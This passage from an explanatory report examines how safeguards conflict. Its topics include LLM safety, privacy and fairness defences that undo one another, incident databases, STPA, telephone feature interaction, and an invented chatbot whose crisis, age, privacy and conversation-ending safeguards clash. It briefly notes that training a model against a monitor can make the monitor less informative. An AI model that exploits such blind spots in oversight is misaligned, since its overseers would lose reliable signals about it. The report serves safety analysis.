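| Privacy risks | Safety | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Privacy risks | Fairness | 8 | 2 | 5 |

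DAMA, one of the fairness defences, edits parts of a model to reduce gender stereotypes. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised compliance with harmful requests by 72% and refusals of harmless requests by 20%. The edited model got worse at telling the two kinds of request apart, so it had not simply become more or less cautious.

A defence meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model called Zephyr also made the model answer 37% fewer requests for private information but reveal 27% more email addresses in the leakage test. A developer who only counted refusals of direct requests would have concluded that privacy had improved.

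The study's introduction says that fairness defences make privacy much worse, while privacy defences may barely affect fairness or may even improve it. The results support the first claim. All 12 privacy measurements got worse under fairness defences, and one of these defences raised email leakage by 71% in the model Mistral. The second claim is too optimistic, because 8 of the 15 effects of privacy defences on fairness were conflicts.

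The labels also don't reflect the size of the effects. A rise of less than 1% in failures to recognise stereotypes counts as a conflict, while four toxicity changes of more than 20% count as neutral because the scores varied too much between runs. A relative rise of 71% could mean an increase from 1% to 1.7% or from 40% to 68%, which would have very different consequences for the people whose addresses the model reveals.

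It is also unclear how many of the side effects come from the defences themselves. Earlier research found that extra training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety, and many of the defended models had training that their comparison models did not. The comparison for differential privacy is more convincing because the models with and without it had otherwise similar training. The model with differential privacy complied with harmful requests 45% more often and answered 40% more questions containing stereotypes.

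### Adding a second defence

CrossRiskEval measures the side effects of one defence at a time, but developers often add a defence to a model that already has others, for example when they are asked to remove personal data from a model with safety training. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, tests the effects of adding a second defence, using two safety, two privacy and two fairness defences on six models. The researchers paired defences against different risks and applied each pair in both orders, which made 144 combinations across the six models.

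Let *M*₀ be the original model, *M*₁ the model after the first defence and *M*₂ the model after both. If *S* is the risk that the first defence targets, the share of its benefit that the second defence undoes is

[*S*(*M*₂) − *S*(*M*₁)] / [*S*(*M*₀) − *S*(*M*₁)].

A value of 0 means the first defence is intact, 1 means its benefit is gone, and a negative value means the second defence has strengthened it. The study counts a conflict when the second defence reduces the risk it targets but increases the risk targeted by the first.

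After safety training, the smallest Llama model still gave harmful answers to 46.7% of the test prompts. Applying a method for forgetting private data then raised the figure to 51.0%, which undid 23% of the safety gain. When the same forgetting method followed a different kind of safety training, harmful answers fell from 29.5% to 25.9%. Knowing only that one defence was for safety and the other for privacy was therefore not enough to predict the result.

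Conflicts occurred in 57 of the 144 combinations. Of these, 19 undid less than 5% of the earlier defence's benefit and 10 undid at least half. Each combination was trained only once, so some of the smallest effects might disappear or reverse in another run. Adversarial safety training after a fairness defence produced the most consistent conflict, undoing between 19% and 72% of the fairness gain in each of the 12 combinations. Most models' scores on a general knowledge test stayed close to their original level, so a general loss of ability probably doesn't explain the conflicts.

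The follow-up does not support the earlier asymmetry between fairness and privacy. When a fairness defence followed a privacy defence, privacy got worse in only 1 of 24 combinations. When the privacy defence came second, fairness got worse in 13 of 24. The two studies measured privacy differently. The follow-up tested whether models had forgotten facts about invented authors, while CrossRiskEval used real email addresses and judgements about privacy. Both results may be correct, but a developer can't rely on either as a general rule.

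### Do shared neurons cause the conflicts?

A defence against one risk could affect another risk because both depend on the same parts of the model. In the CrossRiskEval study, Meng and colleagues looked for these shared parts among the model's neurons, small units that become active to different degrees and make some next words more likely. To score a neuron's contribution to a risky answer, they raised its activity from zero to its normal level in 20 steps and added up the effects on the answer's probability. The score is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely.

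Researchers listed roughly the top 0.1% of neurons for each risk. They called a neuron "conflict-entangled" if it was on the lists for two risks but had opposite signs, meaning that turning it up would increase one risk and reduce the other. In one version of Mistral, 26 of the roughly 458 neurons on the fairness list had opposite effects on fairness and privacy.

Meng and colleagues then checked whether each defence had moved most of these neurons in the direction that matched the change in risk. Four of the five safety defences had done so for both fairness and privacy. This is a correlation in a small sample. A stronger test would be to add the defence while keeping these neurons unchanged, then check whether the side effect disappeared. Meng and colleagues suggest this kind of training as a possible future defence.

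They call these neurons "polysemantic" because each has several unrelated meanings. Two lines of research from late 2026 suggest that such neurons are less common than many researchers had thought. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, the interpretability researcher Nick Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons in language models are understandable. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), he estimates that about 90% have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, also finds that neurons are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do.

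*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a model's neurons and what they add to its output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

These findings don't rule out conflict-entangled neurons, which are very rare. The 26 in Mistral are about one in 18,000 of the model's neurons, so they could easily be among the exceptions. A neuron with a single function can also affect two risks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening this neuron to hinder hackers might also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible. Similarly, a neuron that promotes people's names in the output could make a model more likely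 to leak an address but less likely to generalise about a group.

Newer research casts more doubt on the idea that so few neurons cause the conflicts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many for each token (a word or piece of a word) as the smallest. If ordinary predictions depend on so many neurons, a side effect on privacy probably does too. Shared parts of the model remain a plausible cause of conflicts, but the CrossRiskEval study did not show that these particular neurons are responsible.

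The follow-up has a better-supported explanation, which doesn't depend on individual neurons. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and Meng and colleagues looked for directions in these numbers that correspond to a risk. To find the direction for safety, they subtracted the average state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They measured how far each defence moved the model's state along that direction. If the first defence moves it by *a* and the second by *b*, a negative product *ab* means the second defence is reversing the first.

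The earlier protection weakened in eight of 11 selected cases. The two defences moved the model in opposite directions in all eight, and in the same direction in the other three. The size of the reversal did not predict how much of the earlier benefit was lost. One of the smallest reversals coincided with a loss of 70%, and one of the largest with a loss of less than 5%.

Meng and colleagues then added a penalty during training whenever the second defence moved the model back along the first defence's direction. In all six of the conflicts they tested, the damage to the first defence disappeared, and the second defence kept at least 97% of its benefit. This is stronger evidence than the neuron correlations because they changed the suspected cause and the conflict went away. However, they compared the penalty only with no penalty. Penalising movement along random directions might also have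 helped, by keeping the model closer to its earlier state.

A protection might also be easy to undo if it is shallow. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it rather than remove it. A later defence could bring that knowledge back by accident. In the follow-up, though, privacy defences based on forgetting were the hardest to undo. They weakened in only 9 of 48 combinations, and by less than 5% in seven of those.

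### What the pairings leave out

The experiments on language models used fairly small open models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. These experiments can't show how often conflicts occur in the much larger models that companies now offer, or in models whose developers train several protections together from the start.

These experiments also changed only the model itself. CrossRiskEval deliberately excludes filters and other protections around the model. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* compares a wider range of defences, but measures how they affect usefulness and cost rather than other protections. It found that simple rule-based defences preserved a model's reasoning much better than sophisticated ones that have the model reflect, and that defences needing several rounds of checking could become prohibitively expensive. None of the pairings included a monitor, even though training a model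 against a monitor's signal can make the monitor less informative.

The experiments used fixed collections of prompts and involved no users, though the refusal studies used messages that real people had written when they wanted help. A 27% rise in leaked addresses means that a protection has weakened, but the experiments didn't test whether anyone would find those addresses or use them to do harm. The tests also give an error the same weight in every situation, so they can't show what happens in an emergency, when a wrong refusal may do much more harm, or when an operator has hundreds of alerts to review and time for only ten.

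Conflicting protections in a deployed system may also come from different companies. Szyller and Asokan describe a company that buys traceable training data from one supplier and has a second supplier train the model. The second supplier adds its own watermark. If the company then asks for adversarial training to resist attacks, that training erases the data supplier's mark, and the watermark makes the training less effective. Each supplier's product would pass its own tests, and the company might not know that either mark exists.

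## What incident databases can and cannot count

Public databases hold thousands of reports of harm from AI systems in everyday use. Someone could in principle count the safeguard conflicts in them, which would show more about deployed systems than experiments on small models can. No one appears to have published such a count. The databases have no field for safeguard conflicts, and the news reports behind an entry often leave out the facts needed to identify one.

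### Who files, and about what

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or social media post about an AI system that allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Human editors review the submissions and group those about the same event. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which compares AIID with a similar public collection called AIAAIC, reports that AIID had 657 incidents in May 2024. Neither database offers people any incentive to report.

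The OECD runs a monitor that relies on software instead of volunteers. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the events about AI into incidents (where harm occurred), hazards (where harm plausibly could have occurred) and unrelated news. Another model uses three articles about each event to fill in fields such as the title, summary, type of harm, severity, affected people and country. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the monitor.

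Some of those entries are duplicates, because an article that appears more than four days after an event may become a separate entry. In September 2026, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined the OECD monitor with the AIID and AIAAIC, removing duplicates and events without actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents, 6,129 of them only from the monitor.

Crash reports for automated vehicles are different because companies must file them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires 106 named companies to report. If an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before a crash, the company has five days to report it if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved striking a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag or required a tow truck. The company reports most lesser crashes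 monthly. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates 9,574 responses a year, including 445 updates to earlier reports. More than 4,000 of the responses would concern driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver.

These rules leave out much of the harm that a stopped car can cause. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as a physical impact, so companies don't have to report a robotaxi that delays an ambulance without contributing to a collision. Since June 2025, they also don't have to report a crash in which another vehicle hits theirs and causes no more than $1,000 of damage, unless it meets one of the five-day criteria. NHTSA says it intended this change to filter out many cases in which the automated vehicle was standing still. The change reduces the work of reporting minor crashes, but it also leaves out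 records that would be useful for studying the dangers of stopping.

### The Cruise crash as a database entry

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 726* is about the 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her while pulling over. The entry has a title, a short description, a date, an editor's name and four news reports. It lists Cruise as developer and deployer, and an unnamed pedestrian as the party harmed. Software has also classified the incident using a set of risk categories from MIT:

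| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk domain | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Risk subdomain | Lack of capability or robustness |
| Main cause | AI |
| Timing | After deployment |
| Intent | Unintentional |

No field records which safeguard acted or which one it defeated. The classification is reasonable, since the car misjudged the collision, but a car that simply failed to brake could be classified the same way.

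The news reports don't necessarily supply the missing information. Three of the four are about Cruise's settlement with the pedestrian, and the other is a Reuters story from the day after the crash. The Washington Post's *Cruise settles with person dragged under one of its robotaxis* (2024) describes the car dragging her 20 feet "before stopping". It doesn't mention that the car had already stopped once, or that it was trying to pull over, so a reader would probably conclude that the car was slow to brake.

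The OECD monitor's methodology lists no field for safeguards, and the monitor can also merge separate events. One entry, *Safety incidents raise concerns over Cruise and Waymo robo-taxis* (2024), combines the Cruise crash with a Waymo car's collision with a cyclist in Phoenix and a federal investigation of Waymo.

NHTSA's form records one safeguard, the air bag, but only whether it deployed. Another field describes the vehicle's movement before the crash, so it doesn't cover Cruise's pullover, which came after the first impact. A company could explain the pullover in the free-text narrative, but the company writes that narrative itself and can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential.

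### A coding sheet for safeguard conflicts

Researchers could add the missing information by answering five questions about each incident:

1. Which safeguard acted?
2. Which protective function did it impair?
3. What kind of conflict was it: contradictory commands, a blocked action, a used-up resource or removed information?
4. Did an override exist, and did it work?
5. What harm followed, and does anyone dispute the cause?

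Coders should quote a passage to support each answer and write "not stated" when there is none. They should count an incident as a conflict only if a source answers the first two questions and connects the answers.

The table applies the sheet to incident 726 twice, once using only the entry and the Washington Post article, and once adding the engineering investigation that Cruise commissioned. The last column covers an earlier event, described in the OECD's *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023).

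| Question | Incident 726, news only | Incident 726, with the investigation | Blocked ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard that acted | Not stated | Pulling over after a collision | Not stated; the cars "stalled" |
| Function impaired | Not stated | The first stop, which had kept the car from dragging her | Emergency transport |
| Kind of conflict | Cannot be coded | Contradictory commands | Possibly a blocked action |
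| Override | Not stated | Remote assistants, who connected too late | Not stated |
| Harm | Pedestrian dragged 20 feet; critical condition | The same, though the earlier impacts caused some of the injuries | Delayed transport; patient died; Cruise disputes its role |

The investigation clearly shows that incident 726 was a safeguard conflict, which news reports alone would not have shown. The ambulance case remains undecided because the summary treats the stalled cars as a malfunction and doesn't explain why they stopped. It was a conflict if a safeguard stopped them, but an ordinary failure if their software crashed.

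Few incidents have an investigation as detailed as the one into the Cruise crash. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly contain high-level information, which is enough for broad categories and trends. Even basic facts about timing are often missing. Allmendinger and colleagues wanted to date 1,901 incidents by when the harm began, but had to use the database's date for 865 of them. A coder who can't tell when the harm began often can't tell which safeguard acted first.

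### How far coders agree

A count is useful only if different people would code the same incidents in roughly the same way. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p*ₒ is the share of records on which two coders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters a lot for rare events. Two coders who each marked a random 1% of records as conflicts would agree on about 98% of records because both would usually answer "no", but their kappa would be about zero.

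Allmendinger and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 5.5 code every incident and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 code a tenth of them. Agreement between the two models, measured by kappa, was 0.88–0.90 for the type of risk but only 0.66–0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. Opus and a human coder reached a kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents. The human check matters more because models often make the same mistakes.

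These are good results, but deciding how a system failed is harder than deciding what kind of risk was involved. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people code 1,331 incidents involving children. On a sample of 150, Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. The usual minimum is 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. The coding sheet asks for more detail about the failure than their categories did, so agreement could well be lower.

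Jiao and colleagues also gave each incident only one main failure, which makes it hard to record how two safeguards interacted. In one of their cases, a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. They coded this as a reliability failure. They mentioned that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but didn't count that. On the coding sheet, the case would be a harmful false alarm rather than a conflict, unless a source showed that the alarm had weakened some other protection.

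If safeguard conflicts are rare, false positives would also inflate a model's count. Suppose 1% of the 9,001 incidents are conflicts, and a model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag about 259 incidents, of which only 81 would be real conflicts, so its total would be about three times the true number. But a person could check 259 incidents in a few weeks at most, so a reliable count of the conflicts visible in these databases seems feasible.

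### Which conflicts reach a database

Even a perfectly coded database would mainly contain conflicts that somebody noticed and reported. Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps an event must go through to be counted. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

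Small differences at each step can compound into a large bias. As an invented example, suppose a robotaxi crash has a 90% chance of passing each of six steps and a harmful refusal has a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the refusals. If the two were equally common, the database would have about 34 crashes for every refusal.

The real difference could be larger. A car stopped on top of a pedestrian attracts police, cameras and reporters, while someone whose chatbot refuses to answer an urgent question may close the window and never learn that the answer would have helped. We know about Hugging Face's refusals because the company chose to write about them, which is unusual. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the organisations that provide or deploy AI systems report fewer than 2% of incidents.

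The bias can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI leads to more reports in the AIID, while incidents that come to seem routine may get less coverage. According to the paper, underreporting is probably the larger effect. A rise or fall in the number of reports therefore doesn't show whether AI systems are becoming more or less dangerous.

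### Why a count is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded.

A case study by Mengesha and colleagues shows how misleading the total can be. They used a language model to search the AIID for incidents in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and it found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using figures from OpenAI and other sources, they estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations seeking support on these subjects in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated share of bad responses fell from 60% to 33%.

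Those estimates assume that other companies' chatbots behaved like OpenAI's, and Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while harm per use fell at only 59%. Still, a dozen entries clearly can't represent millions of conversations. Some entries also described one person, while others covered thousands. The researchers reduced the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 to three individual cases by removing duplicates and general articles.

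Incident databases don't record how often each safeguard acted. Ten recorded conflicts involving robotaxis' automatic stops would be alarming if the cars had stopped themselves 100 times, but not if they had done so ten million times. The databases also omit prevented crashes, as accident investigations do.

Companies may have some of this information, but regulators don't always ask for it. On its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA warns that companies don't have to submit the size of their fleets or the distance they drive. A company whose cars transmit data automatically may also report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses and successful interventions, because of the extra work for companies. It also declined to require total mileage. It uses the reports to find defects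 that need investigation, not to compare companies, and it can request mileage when it investigates. That is sensible, but it means researchers can't calculate a rate from the reports. California's new requirement to report immobilised vehicles may supply some of the missing information.

Outside road transport, the most detailed reports may stay private. Under a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, companies would report the chain of events behind a serious incident and analyse its root cause. Coders could use such a report to answer most of the questions on the coding sheet. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, the authorities that receive serious incident reports under the EU's AI Act have no mandate to combine or publish them.

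## How to find conflicts and decide which safeguard yields

A jet's thrust reversers redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. Opening them in the air is dangerous, so software keeps them shut until it detects that the aircraft is on the ground. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a landing on a runway so wet that the wheels slid over the water instead of spinning normally. The software did not detect the landing, so the pilots could not open the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

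No component had broken, so an engineer who checked the sensors, software and reversers separately could have passed them all. To find such conflicts before an accident, engineers have to study how the parts affect each other.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for this purpose. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works.

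Analysts first list losses, which are outcomes the people involved consider unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. They then list the hazards that could lead to those losses. For the jet, two hazards are reverse thrust in the air and too little braking after landing. Analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that prevents it. The reversers must stay shut in flight, and the aircraft must slow down in time on the ground.

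The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and programs control what. Each controller sends commands, receives feedback, and has a "process model", its current beliefs about the system. On the jet, the pilots send commands to the software, the software controls the reversers, and sensors report wheel speed and the weight on the wheels. The diagram alone can reveal a conflict, for example if two controllers can send contradictory commands to one component and neither would detect the contradiction.

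The analysts then ask when each command would be unsafe. There are four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas describe as provably complete. This is how they might apply to the software's command to block the reversers:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | A pilot selects reverse thrust by mistake in the air, and nothing stops it |
| Given | The aircraft has landed and needs the reversers |
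| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The block starts only some time after take-off |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The block ends at the first touch of the runway, and the aircraft bounces back into the air |

Finally, the analysts work backwards from each unsafe command to its possible causes, called loss scenarios. On the wet runway, the sensor readings gave the software a process model in which the aircraft was still flying. People can have wrong process models too. When a Tupolev landed softly in Moscow in 2012, its reversers also stayed shut. The pilots assumed the reversers would open as usual and applied high engine power, so the aircraft sped up until it hit a highway embankment. The analysts also look for ways a correct command could fail to take effect, such as a stuck valve.

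The same questions apply to off switches. In the handbook's main example, the crew can switch off the computer that controls an aircraft's brakes. Leaving the computer on is unsafe if it is behaving abnormally, but switching it off is unsafe if it is working and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function.

A safeguard conflict appears in such an analysis as two constraints that a controller can't satisfy together. The reverser software must block reverse thrust in the air and allow it on the ground. It can do both as long as it can detect whether the plane is airborne. When it can't, the designers must either give it better information or decide which constraint yields.

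Analysts should list an unsafe command even if another safeguard is supposed to catch it. Leveson and Thomas explain that the other safeguard may not work in the worst case. This rule is especially useful for finding conflicts because the command may itself disable the other safeguard.

### Feature interaction in telephone software

Telephone engineers have a similar problem with features such as call waiting and voicemail. In *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, Zave (1999) defines a feature interaction as one feature modifying or influencing another in determining how the whole system behaves.

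A classic pair is outgoing call screening, which blocks calls to chosen numbers, and call forwarding. Suppose Alice's phone blocks calls to Carol, but Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. If Alice calls Bob, she reaches Carol anyway. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, describe each feature by the connection before and after it acts:

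- Bob's forwarding: (Alice → Bob) becomes (Alice → Carol)
- Alice's screening: (Alice → Carol) becomes (Alice → recorded announcement)

Forwarding creates the connection that screening is meant to prevent. Kolberg and Magill's method flags a pair of features for closer study when it finds this pattern or one of five others, such as two features that send a call back and forth forever. It tries every way of assigning the roles, because a pair may be harmless when Bob forwards to Carol but not when Carol forwards to Bob. It ignores timing and the numbers on people's screening lists, so it can't show that a problem will occur, but it quickly rules out many pairs.

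Forwarding is a convenience, so this example isn't a safeguard conflict. But an AI system can have the same flaw if a filter blocks a request to one model and an agent then passes the request to another model without a filter.

Sometimes changing the order in which two safeguards run is enough to resolve the conflict. *Developing Approaches for Solving a Telecommunications Feature Subscription Problem* (2014) gives the example of a do-not-disturb feature that blocks a call before the call log can record it. If the log comes first, both features work. A developer could similarly run a misuse monitor before the tool that strips names from the records, although the monitor would then have access to the names.

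Software can find interactions, but people have to decide which ones are bad. Zave describes Alice forwarding her calls to Bob while Bob forwards his to Carol. Alice's calls should go to Carol's phone if Bob is Alice's secretary and is temporarily working there, but not if Alice is only borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday.

### Analysing safety and security together

Safety engineers study accidents and security engineers study attacks. If each group draws its own diagrams, a conflict between their safeguards may not appear in either set. Combining the diagrams helps only if the notation can express the conflict. For the electric lock from the beginning, someone comes to harm if

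(fire AND locked) OR (burglar AND NOT locked).

A standard fault tree uses only AND and OR, so adding another bad event can never make the outcome better. It therefore can't show that a locked door is bad in a fire but good against a burglar. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of joint methods, notes that expressing this kind of conflict, called antagonism, requires some form of negation. Standard attack trees and two of the combined notations can't express it either.

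The diagram also needs to cover the response to an incident, such as the blocked server repair described earlier. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* connects that case to a real outage at Facebook, in which someone had to go to the machines in person.

### A chatbot with four safeguards

These methods can be combined in a small invented example. A company's chatbot has four safeguards:

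- A self-harm filter withholds details of methods and shows a crisis message with emergency numbers.
- An age restriction locks accounts that seem to belong to children until the user proves their age.
- A privacy rule deletes each message once the chatbot has answered it, and forbids keeping identity documents.
- An ending function closes a conversation after repeated insults, to protect the staff who review conversations and possibly the model.

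A 15-year-old has swallowed a bottle of pills and now regrets it. She is frightened and swearing at the chatbot. The chatbot needs to tell her immediately to call emergency services, and it would help if the conversation stayed open while she did.

| Pair | What can happen to her | Kind of conflict | What yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm filter, age restriction | Her account locks before the crisis message appears | Blocked action | The age restriction, for crisis help |
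| Self-harm filter, privacy rule | She writes "I feel so sleepy", but her message about the pills is gone | Removed information | The privacy rule, until the conversation ends |
| Self-harm filter, ending function | The filter signals that the conversation should continue, but her insults close it | Contradictory commands | The ending function |
| Age restriction, privacy rule | The chatbot can't keep her proof of age, so it asks again | Removed information | The age restriction, until she is safe |
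| Age restriction, ending function | Either can shut her out | None between them, but both block help | Both |
| Privacy rule, ending function | Deleted insults don't count, so the conversation stays open | Removed information, which happens to help her | The ending function |

The choices depend on how bad each harm is and whether anyone can undo it. A delay in treatment could kill her. A few more insults would do little damage, and a crisis message is suitable for a child. No safeguard has to yield completely. The age restriction can still block adult material, and the filter can still withhold details of methods, because a poison centre can judge how dangerous the pills are. The crisis message could follow the clinicians' protocol tested on posts about suicide.

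It is harder to decide whether the company should give her location to an ambulance service. Doing so might save her life, but some users already fear that asking for help will bring the police to their door, and they might stop telling the chatbot when they are in danger.

An override should require stronger proof when a false claim could do more harm. Users could pretend to be in danger to keep the system from ending a conversation, but they would gain only a crisis message and a somewhat longer conversation, which is too little to justify asking everyone for proof. Security defenders should be verified because their access unlocks help that an attacker could use.

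Anthropic has already adopted one of these priorities. When it let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

Fixing a conflict between one pair of safeguards can worsen a conflict between another pair. If the privacy rule keeps messages until the conversation ends, the self-harm filter can connect the pills with the sleepiness. But the ending function can then also count the insults, so it is more likely to close the conversation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) therefore returns to the STPA checklist after designing the controls, to check whether they introduce new problems.

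Three safeguards can still fail together after every conflict between two of them has been fixed. Suppose a user's first message is only "I took all of them", which the filter doesn't recognise as dangerous. She then insults the assistant, so the ending function closes the conversation and the privacy rule deletes it. When she opens a new conversation and writes that she feels sleepy, that message alone doesn't trigger the filter. If either the ending function or the privacy rule were missing, the filter could check both messages together. The failure requires all three safeguards, so checking pairs would not reveal it. A simple solution is to show emergency numbers whenever a conversation closes.

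### How quickly the combinations grow

With *n* safeguards, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. The chatbot's four safeguards make six pairs and four triples. Ten safeguards make 45 pairs, 120 triples, and 1,013 groups of two or more in total. If a team took half an hour to check each group in just one situation, such as a user in danger, the pairs would take about 23 hours, the triples another 60, and all the groups together more than 500.

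Many pairs of safeguards may interact. *Making a Simple Interface Complex* (Griffeth, 1996) examined eight common telephone features, including emergency calls, and 20 of the 28 possible pairs had specified interactions, 37 in total. AI safeguards may interact less often, because telephone features share a very small set of signals. Pressing the same button can mean "answer the other call" or "add a person", depending on which feature is active.

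A team can save time by first listing what each safeguard needs and what it stops, deletes or uses up. Lists for ten safeguards are quick to write, and a pair needs close study if one safeguard stops, deletes or uses up something the other needs. For example, the privacy rule deletes messages that the self-harm filter needs.

Shared resources need a separate check because checking safeguards in pairs can miss the problems they cause. If three safeguards each take up 40% of a reviewer's time, any two fit into the working day, but all three need 120%. Adding up the demand on each reviewer, computer or network connection finds these overloads without studying all 120 groups of three.

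### Fixed priorities

The simplest remedy is a rule for which safeguard takes priority. Cisco's *System Description Release 4.4* (2007), a manual for a telephone switch, contains long tables of such rules. During a call to the US emergency number, 911, the switch turns off call waiting so that no tone interrupts the conversation. It also ignores the button that would put the operator on hold.

Such rules act quickly and are easy to test, but they apply even when they do harm. A caller already talking to the emergency operator can't use that button to add an interpreter or a neighbour with the patient. The manual's tables also list the emergency service among the features that call hold turns off. This may rarely matter, since a caller can add an emergency operator to an existing two-way call. But the telephone company could not change the rule if it did cause trouble, because the tables are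 built into the switch.

A fixed priority can also hide that the lower-priority safeguard is doing nothing. In an example from Zave, two features for handling a busy line are both switched on, but only the higher-priority one acts. Anyone who reads the other feature's description would expect it to work.

Alternatively, both safeguards can yield a little. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) tested this on pairs of conflicting features in autonomous drones. Relaxing the requirements of one or both features satisfied those requirements better overall than giving one feature priority. According to the paper, this may not suit very critical functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss of performance is unacceptable. The chatbot's crisis message is probably in this category, so it should have a fixed priority.

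### What hospitals learned about overrides

Hospitals need overrides because a doctor treating an unconscious stranger may not have permission to open the patient's records. US health privacy rules require an emergency access procedure for electronic records. In a common procedure called "break the glass", the doctor enters a reason, the record opens, and the system logs the event for later review.

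In a 2006 paper, Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the logs of a similar system in Central Norway. In one month, staff used the exception almost 300,000 times. They used it on more than half of the patients whose records appeared in the logs, and over 40% of users used it at least once. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that it was too common to count as an exception.

No one can tell from the logs how much of this was abuse. Many of the stated reasons were standard phrases or too vague to be useful, and there were too many entries to check. At one minute each, 300,000 entries would take 5,000 hours, or about 30 people working full-time for a month. An employee who looked up a neighbour out of curiosity would be hard to find among thousands of colleagues doing their jobs.

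Heavy use probably means that the normal permissions didn't fit the way people worked, not that most staff were behaving badly. Røstad and Edsberg recommended using the logs to improve those permissions, which would also make the remaining exceptions few enough to review. AI companies could use logs of filter overrides in the same way, and should change any filter that customers override every day.

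Making the override harder to use would reduce abuse but cause delay. Requiring a second person's approval is a "both must agree" rule, so it would also block more of the necessary overrides, for example at night, when there may be no second person. Hospitals mostly give the doctor access first and review it later, which is reasonable when a delay could kill the patient and the harm from a wrongly opened record is usually smaller. That would be a poor rule for an override that unlocks help with a biological weapon, because a later review could not undo the harm.

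### Reduced function and separate fallbacks

A system can give up its less important or more dangerous functions first instead of stopping completely. An agent that manages a building could lose the power to make purchases and change settings but keep running the ventilation. However, this creates more states for engineers to test, and people may not realise which functions are gone. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) treats graceful degradation and incompatible safety goals as open problems.

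A separate fallback can provide protection when the main system stops. For the chatbot, it could be a plain page of emergency numbers that loads without the model, the age check or the user's account. The page can't tailor its information to the user's needs, but it has few ways to fail.

The fallback must not depend on whatever has failed. Leveson and Thomas describe a 2013 battery incident on an aircraft in which the ventilation system should have directed smoke out of the cabin. But the unit that powered it shut down because of the same battery malfunction, so the valves did not move. A fallback page on the chatbot's own servers could fail in the same way.

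A fallback also needs enough capacity for everyone who will use it at once. Waymo's telephone hotline, for example, became overloaded during the San Francisco blackout, when the city most needed it.

### Testing safeguards together under load

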